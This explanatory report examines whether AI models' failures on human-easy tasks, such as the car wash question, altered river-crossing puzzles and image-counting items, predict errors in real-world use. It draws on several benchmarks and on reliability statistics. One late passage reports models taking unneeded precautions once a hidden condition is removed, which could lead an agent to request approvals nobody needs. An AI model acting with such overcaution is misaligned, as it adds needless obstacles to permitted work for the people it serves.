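# Whether AI failures on human-easy tasks predict unreliability in real-world use

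## What are human-easy failures, and what would it mean for them to predict anything?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, and often images, and then write answers to requests. They have become very good at some hard tasks. Their achievements include a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasts these achievements with elementary tasks that the same models can still fail. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" because the line between what a model can and cannot do does not follow the line between what people find easy and hard.

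A human-easy task is one that most people solve without special training and that some AI models get wrong. Whether a task meets this definition depends on the particular people and models, so it needs checking and can change over time. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test with more than 200 questions about everyday situations, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants, which means they missed about one question in six. Its makers have struck out their statement that this baseline beat every model they had tested.

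A test of easy questions takes minutes to run, while counting the errors an AI system makes once people use it for coding, analysis or other work can take months. If the test predicted those errors, buyers and developers could use it as an early warning. If it didn't, they could learn little about a system they were considering from a screenshot of a silly answer.

### Three kinds of easy task

A trick question is a short question whose obvious-looking answer is wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their car washed at a car wash 50 metres from home and asks whether to drive or walk. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there too, so the answer is to drive. The major models that Jo tested on a 100-metre version in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recommended walking. Wu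 and colleagues also wrote 1,145 requests with a related trap, where each includes numbers that could be used in a calculation but has an impossible premise that makes the calculation pointless. In one, someone plans to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station.

An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle with a change that makes the familiar answer wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 of them for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One alters a river-crossing puzzle in which four people and their supplies must cross in a boat, raising the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg. The people weigh 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg and the supplies 20 kg, for a total of 290 kg, so one trip is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, added up the 290 kg correctly and noted that this was within the limit, but still answered five trips. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues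 (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*.

A perceptual probe is a question about an image that a person answers by looking. One of Kelly and colleagues' images shows a group of coffee mugs, and the question is how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. The short distance in the car wash question and the famous solution to the river crossing both point towards a wrong answer, but nothing in the mug question does. The model only has to find the mugs, check each one for steam and keep count. A single score that pools all three kinds of task may therefore mix different weaknesses.

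The people who write these tests look for questions that models fail. Wu and colleagues used a strong model's failures to select and revise their requests, and they say their benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often those weaknesses appear in everyday use. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to try again if large models still solved the changed puzzle. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. So a 20% failure rate on such a test does not mean that models fail a fifth of ordinary easy questions. The test may still rank models sensibly, although a model is at some disadvantage if its own mistakes were used to choose the questions.

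### Accuracy and reliability

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary from one run to the next. We therefore need to distinguish accuracy from reliability. Accuracy is the average share of answers that are right, while reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results across repeated runs and small changes to the task.

Three measures show the difference: pass@1 is the chance of success on one try, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* tries succeed.

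Suppose that two models both have a pass@1 of 90% on the same 100 questions. The steady model gets the same 90 questions right every time, so its pass@4 (at least one success in four tries) and its pass^4 (success on all four) are both 90%. The erratic model has a 90% chance of getting each question right on every try, so its pass@4 is 99.99% (1 − 0.1⁴), but its pass^4 is only about 66% (0.9⁴). Users can learn which questions the steady model gets wrong and avoid giving it those, but the erratic model has no fixed set of questions to avoid. A single-try score would not distinguish the two models. Kelly and colleagues also require a model to answer close variants of the question correctly.

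### The score and the outcome

The question is whether a model's score on human-easy tasks (the predictor) predicts its errors in deployed work (the criterion), such as a fault in software that customers already use, a wrong total in a financial analysis, or a hotel room booked for the wrong night. Such errors are hard to count because most real work has no answer key, some mistakes surface months later, and users fix many others without reporting them. No study so far has directly compared models' scores on human-easy tasks with their error rates in deployment.

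Researchers therefore use agent benchmarks as a stand-in for real-world use. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or code editor. In a typical benchmark, the agent is given a job, such as fixing a bug in a copy of a software project, and a program checks the result. This is much closer to real work than counting mugs, since the agent has to plan and an early mistake can spoil later steps. But benchmark designers choose jobs with clear instructions and outcomes that a program can check. Real requests are often vague, and the person making them may change their mind halfway through.

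A system can also pass the check without doing the work well. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites code-writing systems that scored high on benchmarks but left security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. This is one of 28 deployment cases in which the paper found a gap between benchmark results and usefulness. Because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected cases where the gap appeared, their list cannot show how common it is. Their more general complaint is that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes that readers take them to represent.

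### Three claims that people confuse

The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that a good bar exam result supports a prediction about the student who earned it, whereas an AI benchmark measures performance on its tasks, not intelligence. The prediction about the student relies on long experience of which abilities go together in people, and the same abilities may not go together in a language model.

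In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A (M ∧ A → I). They borrow a procedure from psychological testing in which the researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to fit the evidence. The first step alone helps here, because arguments about easy failures shift between three different inferences.

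One possible claim is that models that fail more easy questions are less reliable than other models. To support it, a researcher would need easy-test scores for a good number of models and error rates for the same models on the same kind of deployed work, and the two rankings would have to match. Because the claim is about reliability and not just average accuracy, the researcher would also have to observe repeated or closely similar jobs.

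A different claim is that a model's failures on human-easy tasks predict which of its real tasks will go wrong. Testing this requires comparing tasks within a single model. If a model misses unstated conditions in trick questions, its errors in deployment should cluster in jobs that depend on an unstated condition, and it should do better on similarly difficult jobs that don't. Ranking models cannot test this claim, because easy questions could put twenty models in the right order even if every model's serious mistakes had another cause, such as outdated information.

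One failure on an easy task refutes the belief that a model that can do hard tasks must be able to do all easier ones. The most sweeping claim is that any such failure shows that no output can be trusted. That would require evidence that errors occur without any pattern, so that a long record of success on one type of job gives no assurance about the next job of that type, and that users have no practical way to check the results. Whether users can check results clearly varies with the work. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so trust in the proof depends on the checker, even if the model that wrote it fails easy tasks.

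### How to tell whether a test predicts

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, called the criterion. A hiring test has it if applicants who score higher go on to do the job better. For AI models, researchers usually measure it with a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho. They rank the models on both the test and the outcome, then measure how closely the two orders agree. A rho of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they show no overall tendency to agree or to reverse, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Because rho uses only the order, it can compare a percentage with a count of errors.

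The table uses invented figures for five models. Rank 1 means the highest score or the fewest errors. The last column shows each model's rank on a broad set of other benchmarks.

| Model | Easy-test score | Easy-test rank | Errors per 100 deployed tasks | Deployment rank | Squared difference between the two ranks | General rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
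| C | 84% | 3 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 28 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 62% | 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With *n* models and no ties, rho is 1 − 6*S*/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *S* is that sum. For five models this gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The easy test's ranking is mostly right, with two pairs of neighbours swapped.

With only five models, a rho of 0.8 or more would occur by chance about once in 15 attempts, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings give a rho that high.

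The last column raises a harder problem. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, and a single dimension, the general capability factor, can summarise much of the difference between models. An easy test might therefore predict deployment errors only because it measures general capability. Incremental validity is what a test adds to a prediction based on other known measures.

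In the invented figures, the general ranking differs from the deployment ranking by one swap (A and B) and from the easy-test ranking by another (D and E). Each comparison gives a rho of 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains between the easy test and deployment after removing what both share with general capability. Here it is (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about −0.05. The easy test has high criterion validity but practically no incremental validity, so a buyer who already knew the general ranking would learn practically nothing from it. Real figures might differ.

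The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude when an agent benchmark is used as a stand-in for deployment. Suppose easy-test scores correlate at 0.8 with an agent benchmark, and the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with success in deployment. The correlation between easy-test scores and success in deployment could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

### The two positions

On one view, easy failures are symptoms of a general weakness. A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash has not checked whether its answer serves the purpose of the request, and nearly all work depends on that check. In The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*, an article from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Meta, said that language models have "no common sense, no understanding of the world, and no ability to plan". Malek and colleagues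 propose judging models by the simplest problem they struggle with as well as the hardest one they can solve, and they urge users to stay careful. Kelly and colleagues focus on consistency. They argue that many automated processes can include a model only if people are confident that it will finish without failing, so developers need to measure a "reliability floor" as well as a ceiling. On this view, easy questions are suited to measuring that floor because a wrong answer can't be excused by difficulty.

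On the opposing view, easy failures are mostly quirks of odd questions that researchers went looking for. Danilevsky, a researcher quoted by IBM, reads challenges like the car wash question as tests of whether a model can guess what a user means, which depends on personalization and experience. The altered puzzles also fit this view. Every model that Malek and colleagues tested did better when they kept the logic of the simplified puzzles but changed the story, so the failures came at least partly from the resemblance to a famous text. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues themselves caution that results on logic puzzles may not carry over to real-world problem-solving. Sometimes the test is faulty. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-examined a study in which models failed every river crossing with more than five pairs of travellers, and pointed out that those crossings have no solution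 when the boat holds three. Defenders of this view add that an agent at work can run its code, read the error message and try again, while a model facing a trick question usually gets one reply.

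## How often do current models get easy questions wrong?

How often models fail easy questions helps show whether those failures are symptoms of a general weakness or rare oddities. The most recent figures come from Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 short questions about text and images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a group of four related questions counted as correct only if the model answered every question in it correctly on all four tries.

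### Writing and filtering the questions

The researchers started from popular posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes. The posts covered logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The researchers built a trial set of 500 questions from these and other sources. Many questions mixed several skills, so the researchers divided the field into 23 narrower skills, 20 of which appear in the finished exam.

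They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that could not have been in the models' training data. Each seed had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 had to get it wrong. The models were two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also checked that the task was simple to explain, that people could do it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd in a model with impressive abilities elsewhere, which Kelly and colleagues call "shock value". 321 seeds met the requirements.

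The finished exam has 136 families of questions, each with one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final set. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private to stop developers from training models on the answers.

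### From one try to sixteen answers

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each try, its pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and its pass^*k*, which requires success on every try, is *p*^*k*. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) notes that pass^*k* comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that use tools and talk to users.

Kelly and colleagues extend these measures to families of four questions, with four answers to each question. A model gets credit for a family under family pass@4 if it solves the family at least once, and under family pass^4 only if all 16 answers are right. They call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap.

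Each model answered every question six times, without web search or code execution. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to average over the 15 ways of choosing four of them. A model with five right answers out of six scores only one third on that question, because five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, scoring 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. On family pass^4, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. None of the 18 models answered every repeat and variation correctly, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026).

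The top five all had a family pass@4 of 100%, so their problem was inconsistency more than a complete lack of ability. But succeeding at least once in four tries is a lenient standard, which someone answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would meet 94% of the time. Part of the gap, which ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, therefore comes from comparing a very lenient measure with a very strict one.

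Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. A person who made mistakes at random at that rate would give 16 right answers in a row only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes may not be random, so they might do much better than that. Neither the single-attempt human score nor perfect human performance is a suitable comparison for the 85.8%.

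### Scattered or systematic errors

The top five models' average of 85.8% could be the result of random slips. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one try doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The probability that it answers correctly four times in a row is then 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, which is close to the top five's average.

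The resemblance is a coincidence, because completing a family requires 16 right answers. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would complete about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶), and one with 98% accuracy would complete 72%. The lowest score among the top five was 80.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra would complete 70% (0.978¹⁶) if its errors were independent, but it completed 92.4%.

So the errors cluster in a minority of families. A model with 97% accuracy makes an average of 0.48 mistakes in 16 answers. If only 14.2% of families contain any mistakes (100% − 85.8%), those families must average about 3.4 mistakes each (0.48 / 0.142), which means the model is wrong about a fifth of the time within them. If errors were independent, many more families would contain mistakes, but each affected family would average only about 1.2.

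A family of questions with three or four mistakes in 16 answers might contain one question that the model nearly always gets wrong, or four that it sometimes gets wrong. The averages fit both patterns. Users could detect the second kind of error by asking again, because the answers would disagree, but they wouldn't detect an error that the model repeats each time.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found the same clustering in arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, they tested three models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on school maths problems built from templates, and found that some failures were systematic. They were studying failures too rare for ordinary benchmarks to measure well. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. A tester who saw no failures would need about 300,000 answers to be 95% confident that a model was that reliable. Humanity's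 First Exam collects 3,264 answers from each model, so even a perfect score would only suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000 on questions like these. By concentrating on the problems where failures were likely, Kim and colleagues reduced the number of answers they needed by a factor of up to 156.

### Why images dominate the errors

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026) breaks these mistakes down in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*: 31% of all wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. One public question, for example, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

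The 73% partly reflects the make-up of the exam. Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so questions with images would account for most errors even if they were no harder for models than text questions. But the error rate on questions with images is at least about twice the rate on text questions.

Developers can let many current models write out more intermediate steps before they answer, but this does not remove the difference. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that has misread where an object is may reason from the wrong position. The overall score probably exaggerates the problem for someone who uses a model only for text, and may understate it for someone who uses it to read diagrams or photographs.

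### What choosing failed questions does to the score

An invented example shows how far a test writer can inflate a failure rate by keeping only questions that models have already failed.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 easy questions, each model always fails 100 and always gets the rest right, so its true failure rate is 1%. If a test writer keeps only the questions that one model fails, that model scores zero on the resulting 100-question test.

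With a panel of five models, the result depends on how far their failures overlap:

| How the five models' failures overlap | Questions kept | Failure rate of each panel model on the test | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two models fail the same question | 500 | 20% | 1% |
| All five fail the same 100 questions | 100 | 100% | 1% |

A model outside the panel might also fail 100 questions in the pool. If its failures are unrelated to the panel's, it will fail about five of the 500 questions in the first test, in line with its true failure rate of 1%. If all 100 of its failures are among those 500, it will appear to fail 20% of easy questions.

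Selecting questions that models got wrong raises the failure rate only when the same questions keep causing errors, and the clustering in Humanity's First Exam suggests that some do. Suppose instead that every model had a 1% chance of error on each try, whatever the question. Five models with four tries each would produce at least one error on about 18% of the questions, so the writer would keep roughly 1,800. When the models tried those questions again, they would fail only 1% of them, because the earlier errors had nothing to do with the questions.

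The leading models in the results are newer than the five on the panel and have probably overcome many of the weaknesses that got questions into the exam. Their error rate on ordinary easy questions of the same types is likely below the 2% to 4% they show here, but the exam alone isn't enough to estimate how far below.

The "shock value" rule may also exclude questions about serious errors that don't look absurd, such as copying the wrong date from a long contract. Future versions of the exam may not measure progress consistently, either. Google DeepMind is running a public competition until December 15, 2026 for everyday questions that models still fail, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later editions. If the questions get harder as the models improve, scores could stay flat while failures in ordinary use become rarer.

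*Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes how wrong answer keys in existing benchmarks hide mistakes that models still make. A tester who sees a score of 97% may assume that the missing 3% comes from errors in the key. The paper proposes "platinum" benchmarks, in which researchers remove wrong keys and ambiguous questions. Because this method looks for faulty questions rather than model failures, it should give a less distorted failure rate, at least for the kinds of question in the original benchmark.

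### BrainBench

A smaller test from March 2026 found much higher failure rates. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) put 100 trick questions to eight Claude and GPT models, five for each of 20 types of trap. In one question, a user whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time. The much older GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 39.7%.

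Tang also measured consistency, the share of questions a model answered correctly in every run. He describes ten runs per question, but his totals, such as 241 right answers out of 300, fit three runs. The last column below shows the consistency each model would have over three runs if its errors were independent.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
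| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% | 6% |

Every model was far more consistent than it would have been if its errors were independent, and the difference would be even greater with ten runs. The models often repeated their results from run to run, although Tang stresses the gap between accuracy and consistency as a sign of randomness. If there were three runs, the best model must have failed between 7 and 16 of the 100 questions every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had almost the same accuracy but differed by six points in consistency.

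All eight models got the same three questions wrong in every run. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but they could also be questions with disputable answers. He designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not collect a formal human baseline, which would settle the matter. BrainBench is therefore weaker evidence about human-easy tasks than Humanity's First Exam.

The failures do not seem to depend on English wording, since average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0% when Tang translated the questions into Chinese. His finding that extended thinking sometimes hurts accuracy is less certain. Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by about three points for both models he compared, but it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about everyday physics by 26.7 points. There were only five of these questions, each asked three times, so the drop amounts to four answers.

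The best model on BrainBench fails about 20% of the time, while the failure rates in Humanity's First Exam are 2% to 4%. These figures measure different things because the models come from different generations, BrainBench contains only trick questions, and both sets of questions grew out of known failures. The results are more similar in how errors are distributed, since in both tests models fail some questions repeatedly and handle most of the others without trouble.

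### What the exam leaves untested

Kelly and colleagues argue for measuring the floor because of the needs of real-world deployment, including work by agents. Their study examines how low the floor is, how far it is below the ceiling, and where that gap is concentrated, but it does not compare exam scores with errors in deployed work. Tang presents BrainBench as a necessary complement to other tests as models enter real-world use, but does not make that comparison either.

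Kelly and colleagues also restricted the exam to single-turn tasks, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply, so that the results would reflect the model and not the tools around it. This makes the scores easier to interpret but less representative of actual use. A deployed system might avoid some of these errors by enlarging part of an image or writing a short program to count letters. It might also make errors that can't occur in a single reply.

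Rojas argues that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time on the exam can still fail most long tasks in deployment if small errors add up. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the chance of success falls below half after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and after 35 steps at 98%. But the exam's results show that errors are not independent. A model could work for much longer than that on a task that avoids its weak spots. On a task that kept hitting them, with an error rate of about a fifth, it would be more likely to fail than succeed after three steps.

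## Do the causes of these failures also operate in ordinary work?

A model's errors on easy questions cluster around particular weaknesses, so their effect on someone's work depends on how often that work exposes those weaknesses. A failure on an easy question helps predict reliability in real work to the extent that its cause is also present there.

Suppose a model gets 40% of tasks wrong when a certain cause is present and makes no other mistakes. It would fail on 0.8% of tasks in an office where 2% involve that cause (0.02 × 0.4), and on 12% in an office where 30% do. A test of easy questions might give a rough estimate of the 40%, but it can't show how much of either office's work involves the cause. For benchmarks in general, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recommends that AI providers report performance by task category so that organisations can reweight the scores for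 their own work.

The 40% may not carry over to ordinary work either, because test writers tend to keep the questions that models fail, and a working system may have tools that remove the cause of a failure. Four causes that researchers have proposed differ greatly in these respects.

### Recall of a familiar template

Training makes a model give high probability to words that followed similar text in its training data. A famous puzzle appears on many websites, nearly always with the same solution. If someone changes one number in the puzzle, almost all of the text still matches the famous version, so the model is still likely to give the famous solution even though it no longer fits.

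One of Malek and colleagues' puzzles concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, and proving this takes some algebra. In the altered puzzle there are 15 purple chameleons, so each can pair off with a yellow one and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that they can all end up the same colour, but it reused the algebra from the original and never showed how the chameleons could do it. A grader who looked only at the final answer would have missed this.

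Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4% of the 97 original puzzles and 17.5% of the altered versions, while o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human annotators found material wrongly carried over from the original in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those, o1 gave almost exactly the original solution and got the answer wrong.

Malek and colleagues tested whether the familiar wording caused the failures by giving new stories to the altered versions of 64 puzzles with simple answers. In one puzzle, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs, and when fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to the third.

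| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The new story helped every model, but it removed only 18% to 28% of these five models' errors. o1 still got 41% of the questions wrong, down from 50%. The football version has the same structure as the chameleon puzzle, which may be enough to make the models recall the old solution. The models may also have been weak at the simple questions themselves. The experiment supports Malek and colleagues' claim that memorisation causes some of the failures, but not their stronger claim that it causes most of them.

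Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a similar drop. Leading models solved nearly all of the 25 original puzzles, but on the 149 variations o3 scored 59.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4% and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 75%. In a variation, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 75%. One answer included an explicit note interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

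Many people would also take the odd phrase for a slip. At work, correcting an apparent slip is often right but sometimes a serious mistake. Most supply contracts allow either party to end the agreement by giving notice. If one contract gives only the buyer that right, a model might still say in its summary that either party can end the agreement, because nearly everything else in the clause matches the usual version. A programmer could run into the same problem with an in-house function that takes its inputs in the opposite order from the well-known public version.

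Neither study tested contracts or code, so these examples are predictions based on the mechanism. They apply only to work that looks standard but isn't. When a contract is standard, recalling the usual pattern gives the right answer. Running code may also reveal an error, but there is no comparable test for a contract summary. A warning may help a little. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use memorised solutions or make assumptions, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

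### Text split into tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The word "strawberry" might become two or three numbers, none of which shows how many times the letter *r* occurs. The model can count them only if it has learned from its training data how those tokens are spelled. It can make the task easier by writing the word out one letter at a time, which usually gives each letter its own token.

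Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often a word or a letter appeared in a short paragraph, and gave them five tries at each task. GPT-4o gave at least one correct answer on every word-counting task, but on only 15% of the letter-counting tasks. Part of this difference comes from longer counts rather than from tokens, since a common letter appears far more often in a paragraph than most words do. o1, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded at every task of both kinds.

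An article about SimpleBench in Big Think calls letter-counting questions a "cheap trick" because they exploit the model's inability to see the characters. That seems fair for most office work, since miscounting letters reveals little about whether a model can summarise a meeting, but less fair for work that depends on individual characters, such as checking serial numbers or keeping an advertisement within a character limit. When Malek and colleagues replaced single-letter names in long logical formulas with random strings of 20 characters, o1's accuracy fell from 75% to 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 80% to 62%. The researchers suggest that models have trouble copying such strings, although accuracy may also have fallen because the strings are unlike anything in ordinary logic problems.

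Users can usually tell in advance whether a task depends on individual characters, and an agent can count them with a line of code. Few of the other causes are as easy to anticipate or avoid.

### Weak extraction of detail from images

A typical vision model divides an image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which it processes along with the words of the question. If the conversion loses the exact angle of a clock hand, later reasoning cannot recover the time. ScienceBlog's coverage of Stanford's 2026 AI Index lists reading an analogue clock among the tasks that AI still fails, even though leading models match or exceed people on PhD-level science questions.

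A model can also misread an image because it resembles a familiar one. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) tested vision models on pictures that look like classic optical illusions but contain no illusion, and the models identified illusions anyway. This resembles the recall of a famous puzzle, but with a familiar picture as the template. A wrong answer about an image doesn't show whether the cause was lost detail or a familiar template, and a sharper photograph would help only with lost detail.

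Visual perception accounts for nearly three quarters of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, and the questions that test it closely resemble real jobs. Counting mugs without steam is much like counting damaged boxes in a warehouse photograph. Reading a gauge, finding a ticked box on a scanned form and clicking the right button in a screenshot all depend on small details and their positions. But the problem disappears if the warehouse keeps its stock list in a spreadsheet, or if the agent reads a web page's code instead of a screenshot. The same job can be risky or safe depending on the format of the information.

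### Unstated assumptions and the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each of the 53 models had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose to drive. When Opper asked each model ten times, five chose to drive every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers.

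The share of correct answers hardly changed with repetition, going from 11 out of 53 (21%) to 106 out of 530 (20%). Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but fewer models succeeded because the standard rose from one correct answer to ten. The repeats did show that some models had passed by luck. Perplexity's Sonar first chose to drive, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them harms the environment. In all ten repeats it made the same argument but chose to walk.

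Opper also asked 10,000 people the question through a survey company, and 71.5% chose to drive. The question therefore counts as human-easy, although more than a quarter of people got it wrong. Wunderlich's comparison of this figure with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, is misleading because each person answered only once. Those who chose to drive might do so every time, while GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question.

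Wunderlich concludes that models with mixed results are the most dangerous in deployed products, because they can pass a test and fail later. This is plausible, but Opper's article presents no data on errors in deployment and goes on to promote the company's own remedy.

#### Distance and the missing car

One explanation is that models respond to the short distance and give too little weight to the purpose of the trip. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Distance shouldn't matter if a model takes into account that the car must be there. But in all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six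 of the models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

A correct answer may not show much understanding either. A model could choose to drive because driving is usually the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, someone has to move a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the edit changes the couch to a lamp.

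Ten models missed a condition that applied in about 0% to 20% of their answers. They more often acted on the condition after the edit had removed it, in 12% to 39% of answers, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition that applied, but it took the unnecessary precaution 18% of the time when the condition didn't apply. A test made up only of trick questions wouldn't detect this second kind of error, which at work might lead an agent to request an approval that nobody needs.

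The original weakness persisted. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

#### Stating where the car is

People who defend the models point out that the question never gives the car's location. *The Car Wash Test* argues that in ordinary conversation, a listener assumes the car is with its owner and can be driven unless the speaker mentions something unusual.

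Jo tested what happens when the model is told where the car is. With only a general instruction to act as an expert adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 trials. When Jo added a user profile stating that the car was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20. When he instead told it to write down the situation and the task before answering, without giving the car's location, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

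This small pilot tested one model on one question, but it suggests that missing information was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues found something similar across many scenarios. Stating the hidden condition outright raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points for the three models that gained most, and by at most 7 points for the others, which had less room to improve.

Wu and colleagues found that models can notice a problem and still carry on. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly handled only 54.8% of requests with impossible premises. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility but went along with the request in 44% of all cases. Models could usually supply the relevant facts when asked about them outside the task. The researchers had selected requests that a strong model failed, so failure rates are likely to be much lower in ordinary use.

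#### From the car wash to the office

Almost every request at work leaves something unsaid. A manager who asks for a meeting with the Tokyo office "first thing tomorrow" doesn't add that people in Tokyo need to be awake. If a model gives too much weight to the details of a request and too little to its purpose, it could make mistakes in many kinds of work.

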